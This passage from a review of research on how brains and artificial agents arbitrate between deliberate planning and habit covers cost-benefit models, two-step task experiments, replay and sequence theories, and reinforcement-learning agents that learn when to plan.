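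The best support for the theory comes from reaction times. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people saw one of two symbols and had to either touch the screen or hold back. They were slower to start responding while they worked out the rule than after they knew it, and they slowed again when the rule reversed. The movement itself took the same time throughout, so general hesitancy is an unlikely explanation.

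People also respond more slowly when they have more options, and this difference disappears with practice. In the model, search takes longer with more options until cached values replace it. However, the model predicts that reaction times rise linearly with the number of options, while real reaction times rise with its logarithm. A habit system alone could also become faster as the values of its options diverge. Keramati and colleagues reply that such a system could not explain why people who know the rule from instructions respond correctly from the start.

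The theory can also explain why Hu's rats formed a habit only when rewards were both numerous and frequent. Numerous rewards make the cached values more certain, so the rats gain less from planning, and frequent rewards mean they lose more by pausing to plan. When rewards were infrequent, the rats lost very little by pausing, so they could have kept planning through all 1,400 rewards.

The evidence on dopamine is less favourable. Keramati and colleagues assume that the background level of dopamine signals the average reward rate, so a higher level should discourage planning. But *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* cites a study in which people planned more in the two-step task after taking a drug that boosts dopamine. This result does not refute the theory, because the drug may also have made planning easier by improving working memory.

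Another weakness is the assumption that planning reveals the exact value of an action. An animal in a completely new situation has very uncertain cached values, so the rule favors planning, even though the animal has no model to plan with. Keramati and colleagues accept this but expect the problem to be brief, because the planner learns quickly and an animal can discover much about a new place just by looking.

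### The value of computation

The same comparison applies to any kind of thinking. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of when a program should stop calculating and act. They treated a computation as an action, whose benefit is a better choice and whose cost is the time it takes:

value of computation = expected value of the choice after computing − value of the best choice now − cost of computing

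With B worth 2 or 7, the value of computation is 6 − 5 − 0.6 = 0.4 at the lower reward rate and −0.2 at the higher one. The program should continue as long as some computation has a positive value. In this theory, a computation can be a single step of a search, so a program can explore one branch and then reconsider. Keramati and colleagues' rule covers only the choice of whether to search for an action's value at all. Judging single steps is harder, because a step may be useful only in combination with others.

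Psychologists apply similar reasoning to mental effort. Kool and colleagues describe a theory by Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) in which the brain computes an expected value of control, which is the reward a person can expect from an action minus the cost of the mental control it requires. Control includes planning and other ways of overriding an automatic response, such as naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green.

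In this theory, effort can count against deliberation even if it takes no extra time. When people can choose between tasks, they strongly prefer those that need less control, although they will do demanding ones if the reward is large enough. A theory that counts only lost time would instead predict that people plan as much as is useful whenever waiting has no downside.

### A task that rewards planning

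To test whether people weigh costs against benefits, researchers need a task in which planning brings some benefit. The original two-step task is a poor choice, because Akam and colleagues found that a planner wins no more often than a model-free learner. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* confirmed this for a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness, and identified five reasons:

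- The chances of reward stay between 25% and 75%, so two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average.
- These chances change so slowly that model-free learning can keep up.
- Rare transitions take the planner to the wrong state on 30% of trials.
- Each second-stage state offers two options, so both states usually contain a fairly good one.
- Each trial brings either a win or nothing, which gives little information about an option's true chance of reward.

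Correcting just one of these problems made little difference in simulations. Correcting all five strengthened the relation between planning and reward about 230 times.

In the resulting task, each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Each planet gives between −4 and +5 points, and these rewards drift over time. A planner who finds that the red planet gives many points can apply this to either pair of ships, whereas a model-free learner has to learn the value of each ship separately.

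About 200 people did the new task online, and a similar number did the original version with the same space story. The table compares the results. To measure the gain from planning, the researchers subtracted what each person would have earned by choosing at random, then estimated how much more a full planner would earn than someone who never planned.

| Measure | Original task | New task |
|---|---|---|
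| Gain from full planning, per trial | 0.01 (rewards of 0 or 1) | 0.51 (rewards from −4 to +5) |
| Correlation between planning and reward | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Median weight on planning | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The gain is about 1% of the range of possible rewards in the original task and 6% in the new one. The paper also gives the gain without the correction for chance, as 0.42% in the original task and 215% in the new one. The second figure is too high, because predicted earnings rose from 0.58 to 1.25 points a trial, an increase of about 115%.

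People planned more in the task that rewarded planning, as a cost-benefit theory predicts. But the new task also made planning easier, because each ship always went to the same planet and people didn't have to combine probabilities. They may have planned more because it took less effort. The researchers also suggest that the possibility of losing points, or the ships' predictable destinations, may have prompted planning without any comparison of costs and benefits.

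The time that planning takes cannot explain why people did not plan even more. They had two seconds to choose, and the chosen ship stayed on the screen for the rest of that period, so choosing quickly did not bring the next reward any sooner. If they were avoiding some drawback of planning, it was probably the effort.

### Raising the stakes

A stronger test changes the reward for planning but not its difficulty. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) did this in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* by telling people at the start of each trial whether its rewards would be five times as large as usual. About 100 people did the spaceship task, and another 100 did the original two-step task.

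High stakes could also make people choose more carefully in general, so the supplement to *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* reports an analysis in which every model parameter could differ between low and high stakes. In the spaceship task, the median weight on planning rose from 0.65 to 0.87 (p = 0.002). In the original task, it rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but this difference was not reliable (p = 0.63). When the stakes were high, people in both tasks more consistently chose the option they valued more, so those who did the original task had noticed the stakes.

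The contrast between the tasks is good evidence against the idea that people simply plan whenever a lot is at stake. The contrast is less clear-cut than it looks from the two p-values, because the weights in the original task varied widely between people and their median did rise. A direct comparison of the two effects gave p = 0.014.

Theories based on reliability do not easily explain this result, because larger rewards do not make either controller's predictions more accurate. Kool and colleagues argue that the theory of Keramati and colleagues does not easily explain it either, because its gain from planning depends on uncertainty in the cached values. This seems too strong, because if the cached values reflect the stakes, multiplying every reward by five raises the gain in the worked example from 1 to 5. The cost of planning depends on average reward over many trials, so it hardly changes,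 and the animal should plan more. The original task is a greater problem for the theory. If planning revealed exact values, as the theory assumes, higher stakes should have increased planning in that task too.

Higher stakes do not improve every kind of mental control. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* reports a preregistered experiment in which 55 people had to resist the automatic tendencies to act when they could win something and to hold back when they could lose something. The theory of expected value of control predicts that higher stakes will help people do this. Participants responded more slowly when the stakes were high but were no better at overcoming the tendencies. They may have made more effort without benefiting from it, or merely become more cautious.

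### A second task, stress and mental speed

If planning uses limited mental resources, people should plan less when something else occupies those resources. Kool and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Otto and colleagues added a memory task to some trials of the two-step task. People saw two numbers that differed in value and in physical size. They had to remember the numbers while making their choices, then say which side had shown the larger value or the larger size. On these trials, their choices relied strongly on model-free learning and showed almost no planning.

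The result shows that planning needs resources that the memory task also uses, but not that people decided planning was no longer worthwhile, because they may have been unable to plan. Daw and colleagues' theory also predicts less planning under load, since a distracted planner makes less accurate estimates. People who are busy remembering numbers may also forget which transition occurred, which would make their choices look model-free even if they were planning.

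In another 2013 experiment, Otto and colleagues found that stress shifted people towards model-free choices, but less so in people with a large working memory capacity. Stress might use up some of the capacity that planning needs, leaving people who have more of it with enough to plan. But the effect may not extend to other tests of habit, since the devaluation experiments with snacks and money gave conflicting results on stress. Those experiments are only an indirect check, because they measured stress with questionnaires and did not induce it.

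*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* points out that it is reasonable to stop planning under load or stress in the original two-step task, because planning earns almost no extra reward in that task. Even a small extra cost could therefore outweigh the benefit. Researchers could test whether people weigh this cost against a benefit by combining the memory task with high and low stakes in the spaceship task. If people can still plan but find it more costly, high stakes should restore some planning.

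Mental speed should matter too, because planning takes slow thinkers longer. In the first row of the worked example, someone who needed four seconds to plan instead of two would forgo 1.2 in reward at the lower reward rate and should rely on habit. In *Processing speed enhances model-based over model-free reinforcement learning*, Schad, Jünger and colleagues (2014) measured speed by how many symbols people could match to digits in two minutes. Faster people tended to rely more on planning in the two-step task, with a correlation of 0.42.

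The analysis included only 27 people, so the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.68. Speed seemed to help only people with good working memory, but this interaction was significant when the researchers split people into two memory groups (p = 0.03) and not when they used the full range of memory scores (p = 0.12). Fast people also learned more quickly at the second stage, where planning plays no part, so they may simply have been better at the whole task.

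Schad and colleagues concluded that faster people won more because they planned more. This explanation is doubtful because the larger study of about 200 people found almost no relation between planning and reward in the same task. Schad and colleagues also recognize two ways that speed could affect arbitration. A slow planner might give up because planning takes too long, or might run out of time and produce estimates too uncertain to use. An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the time limit and the uncertainty of the task independently.

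### Deciding whether to think

Deciding whether to plan also takes thought. If a person has to work out what planning would gain, they must first decide whether that calculation is worth the effort, then whether making that decision is worth the effort, and so on without end. Kool and colleagues raise this problem of infinite regress against theories in which the brain calculates the value of information before each choice.

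Keramati and colleagues stop the regress by making the first decision require little computation. The means and variances are already in memory when the animal has to choose, and a fixed formula turns them into a value of information without any search. Most of the computation comes after the choice, when the animal updates its distributions. The researchers' update method involves demanding calculations after every outcome, so a habit would save time during the choice but still require considerable computation.

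Kool and colleagues propose that people learn from experience how much each kind of control usually pays. The brain could keep one stored value for planning and another for model-free control in each task, and update them as it updates the value of any action. They do not give a formula, but a simple version would be:

V(c) ← V(c) + α[r − cost(c) − V(c)]

Here c is the kind of control the person used, cost(c) is the effort it took, r is the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate. If planning earns 6 on average and takes 0.6 in effort, its stored value settles near 5.4. If habit earns 5 and takes no effort, its value settles near 5, so the person should plan. The regress ends there because the person only needs to compare the two stored values.

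This proposal fits the experiments that varied the stakes. When people learn that planning earns more than habit in a task, multiplying the rewards by five increases that advantage and makes it more likely to outweigh the effort of planning. If planning earns no more than habit, larger rewards don't give it an advantage.

However, the proposal requires people to learn the difference from very noisy evidence. If payoffs in the spaceship task were spread evenly between −4 and +5, average earnings over two sets of 100 trials would typically differ by about 0.4 points by chance, almost as much as the gain of 0.51 from full planning. Most choices also reflect a mixture of the two strategies, so it is unclear which one should get credit for a reward. People probably bring expectations about where planning is useful, from everyday life or from the instructions. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay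 Off?* suggests that such expectations are one reason people plan at all in the original task.

Cues about the task could make this learning easier. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues tested whether people learn to plan more when planning is more useful. They varied how often the spaceship task switched between its two pairs of ships. Frequent switching makes planning more useful because a model-free learner cannot apply what it learned with one pair to the other. They concluded that these task demands guide which strategy people use.

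If this is how people learn when to plan, their decision to plan should be slow to change. Someone who has practised a task that rewards planning should keep planning for a while in a similar task that does not. A person who recalculated the gain from planning before each choice would stop planning sooner.

### How this differs from arbitration by uncertainty

Cost-benefit theories still depend partly on uncertainty. In Keramati and colleagues' model, a beginner plans because the cached values are uncertain, and practice leads to habit by making them more certain. For ordinary training with one lever, the model makes the same prediction as Daw, Niv and Dayan's. The two models differ when uncertainty does not affect which option is better. If option B is worth −1 or 4 and option A is worth 5, an arbitrator that compares variances could still use the planner's estimate for B, but a cost-benefit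 arbitrator would not search.

The learned value of each kind of control depends on the rewards it has brought in the past, not directly on uncertainty. Choosing by learned value and choosing by uncertainty will often select the same controller, because a controller that predicts badly usually brings less reward. The choices can differ when both controllers predict well but planning brings more reward, or when the stakes change.

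Keramati and colleagues set out what three theories, including Dickinson's theory of correlated rates, predict after long training.

| Training | Dickinson's correlation | Uncertainty | Cost and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers together, same food | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two levers together, different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
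| Two levers together, different foods of very unequal value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

The cost-benefit account predicts more planning when the two levers have similar values. If they are equally good, even a little uncertainty leaves the rat unsure which to choose, so planning remains useful. If one lever is much better, the rat can choose it without knowing its exact value.

Holland's rats became insensitive to devaluation when two responses earned the same food, which seems to contradict the second row. But Keramati and colleagues do not count this result as a test, because the rats trained on the two responses in separate sessions and never had to choose between them. Kosaki and Dickinson's experiment is harder to dismiss. Their rats trained with two levers and still responded to devaluation when only one lever was present. According to the theory, the rats should have gained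 little from planning without an equally good alternative, so they should have pressed out of habit. The theory could explain the result only if having a single lever was unfamiliar enough to make the cached values uncertain again.

Researchers also disagree about whether any such arbitrator exists. The review *Hierarchical Action Control* describes this as unknown and questions whether multistage tasks are the best way to find out. The original experiments on habits let animals act at their own pace and discover the consequences for themselves, while people in multistage tasks may not represent the task as the models assume.

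Keramati and colleagues propose a rat experiment that would distinguish their theory from arbitration by uncertainty and would not need a staged choice task. A rat first gets moderate training to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze, so it still plans its route. The experimenters then place it directly in that arm a few times, with food arriving at random or not at all. This makes the planner's estimate of the food less certain but leaves the cached values at the junction unchanged. Finally, the rat starts from the opposite end of the maze, where reaching the same arm requires the opposite turn. If the planner's uncertainty affects arbitration, the rat may revert to its practised turn. If only the cached values and the cost of time matter, it should still head for the original food location.

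## How planning and habit work together

In theories of arbitration, planning and habit each assign a value to the same action, and the brain then chooses between the two values or averages them. But the two could also cooperate. For example, planning could train habits while the animal rests, or habit could complete a plan that would take too long to compute in full. Some results that seem to show competition may come from this kind of cooperation.

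### Planning that trains habits

Kool and colleagues describe Dyna, an algorithm that the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. It combines the quick choices of model-free learning with the planner's better use of experience. Cached values alone determine each choice. Between choices, the program retrieves a state and an action from memory, uses its model to simulate what would follow, and updates the cached value as if the simulated events had happened. The cached values can therefore improve without new experience, as long as the model is accurate and there is time for the simulations.

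*Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) tested whether people learn in this way. Students first learned that choosing picture A led to a green screen and picture B to a blue one. They then chose between A, which paid 2 cents, and B, which paid 1 cent, without moving on to the next screen. Next, they practised on the coloured screens alone, where the best choice paid 2 cents on the green screen and 25 cents on the blue one. Finally, they made ten more choices between A and B without seeing what they earned.

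Only the first step paid in this last part, so a planner who understood the rules should still choose A. A simple model-free learner should also choose A, because it never went from picture B to the 25 cents in one sequence. Dyna predicts a switch to B, because a Dyna learner can join the two steps in simulation. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the cached values of A and B are 2 and 1. One simulated try of A returns 2 + 2 cents, which raises its value to 3. One simulated try of B returns 1 + 25 cents, which raises its value to 13.5. A cached value combines the two payments, so the learner cannot leave out the 25 cents when only the first payment counts.

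Some students had to count tones while they practised on the green and blue screens. The table shows how often people chose B before and after this practice.

| Condition during practice | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no second task | 12% | 56% |
| Experiment 1, counting tones | 11% | 41% |
| Experiment 2, counting tones, 30 trials | 13% | 33% |
| Experiment 2, counting tones, 50 trials | 10% | 54% |
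| Experiment 3, counting tones, no rest afterwards | 12% | 40% |
| Experiment 3, counting tones, three-minute rest afterwards | 11% | 54% |

Counting tones reduced the switch to B, as expected if counting left less capacity for simulation. Extra practice or a short rest made up for this. In a fourth pair of experiments, people counted tones during the final choices instead, which made no difference (Bayes factors of 4.1 and 5.1 in favour of no effect). Counting should have interfered if people had been planning at that point.

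Counting also made people worse at learning which choices gave the most reward on the green and blue screens, and this alone could explain a smaller switch. But in the second experiment, people who counted tones for 50 trials switched about as much as those who did not, even though they learned less well. People may instead have worked out during practice or rest that B was better and remembered this decision, which is harder to rule out. The instructions had told them to consider later rewards as well as immediate ones. Gershman and colleagues accept that other models could produce their results.

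Dyna can also explain why, after enough practice, people's choices in the two-step task still look model-based while they do a demanding second task. By then, planning could have trained the cached values to favour the same choices. It is less clear how Dyna would explain why overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for a devalued pellet. If a rat simulated the press and its result, it would lower the cached value of pressing before it saw the lever again. The theory therefore needs some limit on what the rat simulates.

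### Which memories to replay

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, may carry out such simulations. It contains place cells, each of which fires when a rat is in a particular location. While the rat rests or sleeps, these cells often fire in the order of a route through its surroundings. Neuroscientists call this replay.

An animal has time to replay only some of its memories. In 2018, Mattar and Daw worked out which replay would increase future reward the most. *Exploring replay* describes their rule as a synthesis of Dyna and prioritized sweeping, an older method that gives priority to states that could have led to a surprising event. Each replay updates the cached value of one action in one state, and its usefulness is:

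usefulness of a replay = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal would earn on each visit to that state because the update changes what it does there. Need is the number of times it expects to visit the state, with later visits counting for less, as in the successor representation.

Suppose a rat always takes the turn with the highest cached value. At each of three junctions, a right turn is worth 2, and a replay would correct the value of a left turn.

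| Junction | Correction to the value of turning left | Gain | Need | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | From 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y | From 1 to 6 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Z | From 5 to 9 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The rat should replay junction X first, although the correction there is the smallest. Replaying Z is useless because the rat already turns left.

The rule also predicts the direction of replay. After an unexpected reward, gain is greatest for the places that led to it, so replay should run backwards from the reward. Before a run, need is greatest for the places ahead, so replay should run forwards. Recordings from rats show both patterns.

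Replay in people only partly fits Mattar and Daw's rule. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. But after learning the outcome, they replayed the paths they had visited less in the recent past. Those paths would usually have low need, and the researchers think this replay preserves memories. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* also links replay to how people revise their plans, and examines whether prediction errors determine which memories they replay. Under Mattar and Daw's rule, an error matters only if correcting it would change behaviour.

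Mattar and Daw's rule has the same regress problem as some theories of arbitration. To know the gain from a replay, the brain would have to work out the update before deciding whether to make it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* avoids this calculation by selecting replays based on how often the animal has had an experience and how the places connect. In simulated mazes, this simpler method helped learning almost as much as Mattar and Daw's. Brains could therefore produce similar replay without calculating gain and need.

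### Plans that end in a habit

Habits may also shorten a plan while the animal is making it. In 2016, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues proposed that people search a few steps ahead and then use a cached value for everything beyond:

Q(s,a) = expected reward over the next d steps + γᵈ × expected cached value of the state reached

With d = 0, the person uses only cached values, and with unlimited d, they search the whole tree. The method works best when the cached values are accurate for later states and planning is needed only for early ones.

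Kool and colleagues describe the experiment, which added a third stage to the two-step task. Suppose option 1 usually leads to state A, which usually leads to C, while option 2 usually leads to state B, which usually leads to D. A person chooses option 1 and wins at the third stage. The table shows which first choice each method favours next, if all values were equal beforehand.

| Transitions before the win | Cached values only | One step of search | Full search |
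|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Common, then rare | Stay | Stay | Switch |
| Rare, then common | Stay | Switch | Switch |
| Rare, then rare | Stay | Switch | Stay |

For example, the person reaches D through A after a common transition and then a rare one. With full search, the person would go back to D through B, which usually leads there. With one step of search, the person would register only that A turned out well.

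People chose as if they searched one step ahead, and under time pressure they chose as if they used only cached values. They may have ignored the second transition because they misunderstood a complicated task, but that would not explain why the first transition also stopped affecting their choices when they had less time. But time pressure could interfere with any kind of planning, so this result alone does not show that people deliberately adjust how far ahead they search.

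People also shorten a search by pruning it. Huys and colleagues (2012) asked people to plan sequences of moves that each won or lost money. They tended to stop considering a sequence once it included a large loss. If one sequence loses 70 and then wins 140, and another loses 20 and then wins 20, someone who stops at the loss of 70 never discovers that the first sequence is better. People did this even when it cost them a lot of money, and a general dislike of losses could not fully explain it.

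Huys and colleagues attribute this automatic pruning to a Pavlovian reflex, like the tendency to hold back when something bad is likely. The experiment shows that an automatic reaction can limit planning, but it doesn't show that people learned the reaction through repetition, so the pruning may not be a practised habit.

### Planning whole sequences of actions

Dezfouli and Balleine propose that habits are parts of longer sequences. With practice, a rat may combine pressing a lever and approaching the food magazine into a single unit, a process called chunking. A goal-directed controller then decides whether to start the unit, and the actions run in order without checks on their individual outcomes. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, this explains why habits are fast and why an animal may finish a sequence that no longer suits the situation.

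The clearest evidence comes from the second choice in the two-step task, which most studies do not analyze. In Dezfouli and Balleine's version, each second-stage state was a slot machine with two arms. If people had just won and repeated their first choice, they tended to pull the same arm as before, even when a rare transition had brought them to the other machine. This tendency was weaker when they changed their first choice, so it was not just a preference for that arm. They also responded in under 379 milliseconds when they completed the old sequence, compared with over 437 when they did not. This difference was not significant after a loss, so it was not just the extra time needed to switch arms.

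Rats developed the same pattern without instructions. Early in training, they tended to begin a trial with whichever action had come just before the last reward, as if the task had only one stage. Later, they repeated the first action of the rewarded trial instead. When they did, they also tended to repeat the second action, even if a rare transition had taken them to a different state. A planner that could choose either single actions or sequences explained the rats' choices better than a mixture of planning and model-free learning.

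Evidence from lever pressing is more mixed. In one study, devaluing the pellets reduced lever presses less when rats followed the press with an approach to the food magazine than when they pressed without approaching it. But the pellet is also the reason to start the press-and-approach sequence, so a planner should stop choosing that sequence once the rat no longer wants pellets. Dezfouli and Balleine reply that devaluation affects a sequence if the outcome belongs to the sequence as a whole, but not if it belongs to a response within it. Their reply does not explain what makes the sequence worth starting when pellets are its only reward.

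In another experiment, rats learned two sequences of responses that earned different foods. Devaluing one food made the rats perform its sequence less often, although the individual responses looked habitual. This is good evidence that goal-directed control can operate on sequences, and a problem for theories in which a habitual sequence has no link to value.

### Habits that choose goals

Cushman and Morris (2015) propose the opposite arrangement, in which cached values select a goal and planning finds a way to reach it. Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist. Getting interviews was useful yesterday and probably will be today, so the journalist can choose that goal without much thought. The journalist still has to plan how to get each interview, because interviewing a president requires a different plan from interviewing a dissident.

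Cushman and Morris tested whether people choose goals by habit, using a task with four actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 usually led to a red one. Any of the four occasionally led to a green state instead. Suppose a person chooses action 1, lands in green and wins. A planner would learn nothing from the win about whether blue or red is better, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. A simple model-free learner would now favour action 1, but not action 3. In several experiments, people became more likely to choose action 3 as well, as if they had credited the win to the goal of reaching blue.

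The two theories predict different errors. A person who runs a fixed sequence repeats the second action in the wrong state, which cached values for goals would not explain. If people instead credit the goal, they transfer the reward to action 3. A stored sequence would not explain that transfer, because action 3 was not part of the rewarded sequence. The evidence supports both effects, and they are compatible, since someone could choose a goal by its cached value and then plan how to reach it with practised sequences.

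It is less certain that people select goals by habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* objects that a habit traditionally produces a movement, so choosing a state to aim for belongs to goal-directed control. Participants in Cushman and Morris's experiment may also have planned with a false belief, such as that aiming for blue was lucky. The experiment showed that a reward can influence later goals when it should not, but it did not include a devaluation test.

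A rat experiment suggests that a situation can bring an action to mind before the animal evaluates that action. Ostlund and Balleine trained rats to alternate between two actions, so that the food from the first always came before the second. They then withheld food until the rats stopped responding. When the rats next received the first food for free, they performed the second action, even if the experimenters had devalued that food. The food had acted as a signal for the next action, as in a stimulus-response link. In a related experiment, rats performed the second action less vigorously when the food it earned had been devalued. Habit therefore seems to bring an action to mind, and goal-directed control influences whether and how strongly the rat performs it.

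### A default that deliberate control can override

These theories assume two controllers from the start. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, instead ask why a brain would develop two. They simulated an agent with two recurrent neural networks of the same size that receive the same information. A control network always chooses the action, and a default network learns to predict what the control network will do. Training adjusts both networks to maximize:

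expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default + difference between control and default)

The constant λ (lambda) here sets how much simplicity matters relative to reward. The complexity term pushes the default towards a simple rule, and the difference term discourages the control network from departing from that rule. The size of the penalty depends on how strong the default is:

difference = Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

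Here π(a) is the probability that the control network gives to action a, and π₀(a) is the default's probability. Suppose the control network gives a 10% probability to pressing a lever and 90% to grooming. The difference is 0.37 if the default gives pressing a 50% probability, but 1.76 if it gives pressing 90%. The penalty for overriding a strong habit is therefore nearly five times as large.

In one simulation, the agent had to reach one of two goals in a grid. A cue showed which goal was correct, and one goal was correct on 90% of trials. The default network learned to ignore the cue and go to the more common goal, while the control network used the cue. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common goal. The two networks began with the same structure and information, so the limit on complexity produced the division between them.

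The longer the agent had trained on a rewarded lever, the longer it kept pressing after the rewards stopped, because the default had come to favour pressing. Removing the default reduced this persistence, as damage to the dorsolateral striatum does in rats. The default learns from mismatches between its predictions and the control network's behaviour, much as habits are learned in theories based on repetition.

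The results for the two-step task support the theory less strongly. In most settings, both networks mixed planning with model-free learning. The researchers searched through many settings to find a clear division, in which the control network behaved like a planner and the default network like a model-free learner. This division required a complexity penalty 100 times as strong as in most of their other simulations. The mixture could explain the mixed choices that people make, but the variation across settings also means that the theory can fit several different results.

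The simulations don't show that the control network carries out a tree search. The network received a signal for which transitions were currently common, so it could have learned a separate rule for each case, much like the model-free agents that Akam and colleagues found could imitate planners. Moskovitz and colleagues point to other work in which recurrent networks did learn to plan. In their own study, they compared general patterns of behaviour without fitting the theory to individual people or animals, and they did not simulate outcome devaluation.

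### Competition reconsidered

Several findings that researchers have offered as evidence of competition fit these accounts about equally well.

| Finding | Explanation by competition | Explanation by cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step choices mix planning with an overall effect of reward | The brain averages two sets of values | A planner sometimes repeats a rewarded sequence |
| A second task or time pressure reduces planning | Habit takes control | The planner searches fewer steps or chooses sequences, which need fewer evaluations |
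| Damage to the dorsolateral striatum restores sensitivity to devaluation | The goal-directed system no longer has a rival | Fast habits no longer finish before the animal evaluates them, or the default no longer resists change |
| Disrupting the prefrontal cortex reduces planning | Habit wins by default | The network that overrides the default has stopped working |
| Overtrained rats become sensitive to devaluation during a long extinction test | A falling reward rate makes planning worthwhile again | The practised sequence breaks up into single actions |

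The sequence account explains the first finding best because it also predicts the second choice in the task. The usual mixture of planning and model-free learning does not explain why someone would pull the same arm when facing a different slot machine. The lesion results give less reason to prefer either explanation, since both predict the lesion's effect on behaviour.

*Hierarchical Action Control* describes a result that seems to support the view that the two systems compete. When overtrained rats receive the devalued food for pressing, they soon stop. Rats with damage to the goal-directed system keep pressing, even for food they will not eat. This suggests that goal-directed control normally suppresses the habit. But a planner that withholds a sequence, or a control network that overrides a default, would also suppress the habit. The result therefore shows that one kind of control can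 restrain the other, but not that the two compete as equals.

Even when planning and habit cooperate, the brain still has to arbitrate between them. If it plans until it reaches a habit, it has to decide how far to search, and if it can use action sequences, it has to decide when to choose single actions instead. The value of computation could guide both decisions. Kool and colleagues predict that larger rewards should make people search further ahead in the three-stage task and rely less on habit when they choose goals.

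## Artificial agents that learn when to plan

Researchers who study rats and people have to infer how accurate each controller is and how much time or effort planning takes. They can set both in an artificial agent, and they can inspect or alter whatever the agent has learned. In some experiments, they give the agent a planner and train it to decide when to plan. In others, they train a network without a planner and then look for signs that it has developed one.

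### Choosing between a reactive policy and a planner

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) gave simulated agents a planner and a reactive policy, which is a learned mapping from situation to action that involves no search. They then trained a selector to choose between the two. The reactive policy consisted of four neural networks that had learned to imitate the planner on only half of the tasks, so their moves were close to optimal on those tasks but could be poor on the others.

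The planner used A*, a standard search algorithm, with a perfect model of each task. It could make a short, medium or long plan, and the agent then carried out the whole plan without revising it. Every move took one unit of time, and planning took extra:

time for a plan of k moves = k + αk

The constant α, usually 0.5, is the planning time per move, so planning and making ten moves took 15 units of time. Ten reactive moves took 10 units, but planning was still better if the reactive policy would have needed more than 15 moves to get as far.

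Planning is therefore worthwhile when it saves more time than it takes, as in Keramati and colleagues' rule. However, the selector learns through reward which choices bring the agent to its goal soonest, rather than using a formula to calculate the time saved.

Labiosa and Hanna gave the selector the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, with a history of four such observations. They did not let it see the task itself, because an unfamiliar scene could mislead it just as it misleads the reactive policy. The selector's inputs are all available without a search, so deciding whether to plan takes almost no time.

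In tasks with a fixed set of moves, the uncertainty is:

u = −Σₐ P(a) ln P(a)

P(a) is the average probability that the four networks give to move a. If all four are certain of the same move, u is 0. If two are certain of "left" and two are certain of "up", u is 0.69. But u is also 0.69 if each network gives both moves a 50% chance, which could happen in a familiar place where the two moves are equally good. A high score can therefore reflect either a lack of experience or a harmless tie. In tasks with continuous movement, the score measures only how much the networks disagree.

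The table compares the selector with agents that always reacted or always made plans of one length. A return is the total time used, written as a negative number, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Selector | Always react | Best fixed planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 (medium plans) |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 (medium plans) |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 (long plans) |
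| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 (long plans) |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 (short plans) |

The selector did best in all five tasks, but its advantage ranged from 4% less time in Navigation to 59% less in Fetch, where a robot arm has to reach around obstacles. Box Push is a small version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In DoorKey the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. Medium plans may happen to match these stages, which would explain why always making medium plans worked almost as well as choosing.

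### What the selector depends on

Labiosa and Hanna retrained the selector with one input removed at a time. Its average return across the five tasks was −24.1 with all inputs, −36.8 without the uncertainty score and −43.5 without the history. Removing the history hurt performance most in Box Push, where the return fell to −110.7. A single uncertainty score does not show whether the agent is making progress or has been stuck for several moves.

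Without the uncertainty score, the selector still beat the best fixed strategy in Fetch, but it did much worse in Box Push and about as well in the other three tasks. Most of the benefit of choosing therefore depended on information about how competent the reactive policy was. The distance to the goal mattered less, and the selector did slightly better in Box Push without it.

When the researchers raised the share of familiar tasks, the share of reactive choices also rose, and when every task was familiar, the selector stopped planning. It also planned less when planning took more time, even though this led to some poor moves in unfamiliar tasks. But the proportions of short, medium and long plans hardly changed, so the selector had learned when to plan but not to shorten its plans when planning took longer.

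Random disturbances to the agent's movements also reduced planning. A low level of noise raised the share of reactive choices from about 45% to 70% and cut the share of long plans from about 20% to 5%. People in Lee and colleagues' task likewise relied less on planning when transitions became less predictable. In the artificial agent, though, part of the effect comes from the design, because the agent had to follow a plan to its end even after a disturbance pushed it off course. With still more noise, short and medium plans became slightly more common again, since reacting was no better than before in unfamiliar tasks.

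In a further experiment, the reactive policy kept learning. Whenever the selector chose to plan, the researchers stored the planner's moves and trained the four networks to imitate them. As the networks learned from these examples, their outputs came to agree, and the selector gradually stopped planning in all three tasks tested (Box Push, DoorKey and Maze).

This resembles the shift from planning to habit in overtrained rats. It is especially close to Miller and colleagues' theory, in which the habit system learns by copying what the goal-directed controller does. However, Labiosa and Hanna did not test whether the reactive policy would keep pursuing a goal that lost its value after training.

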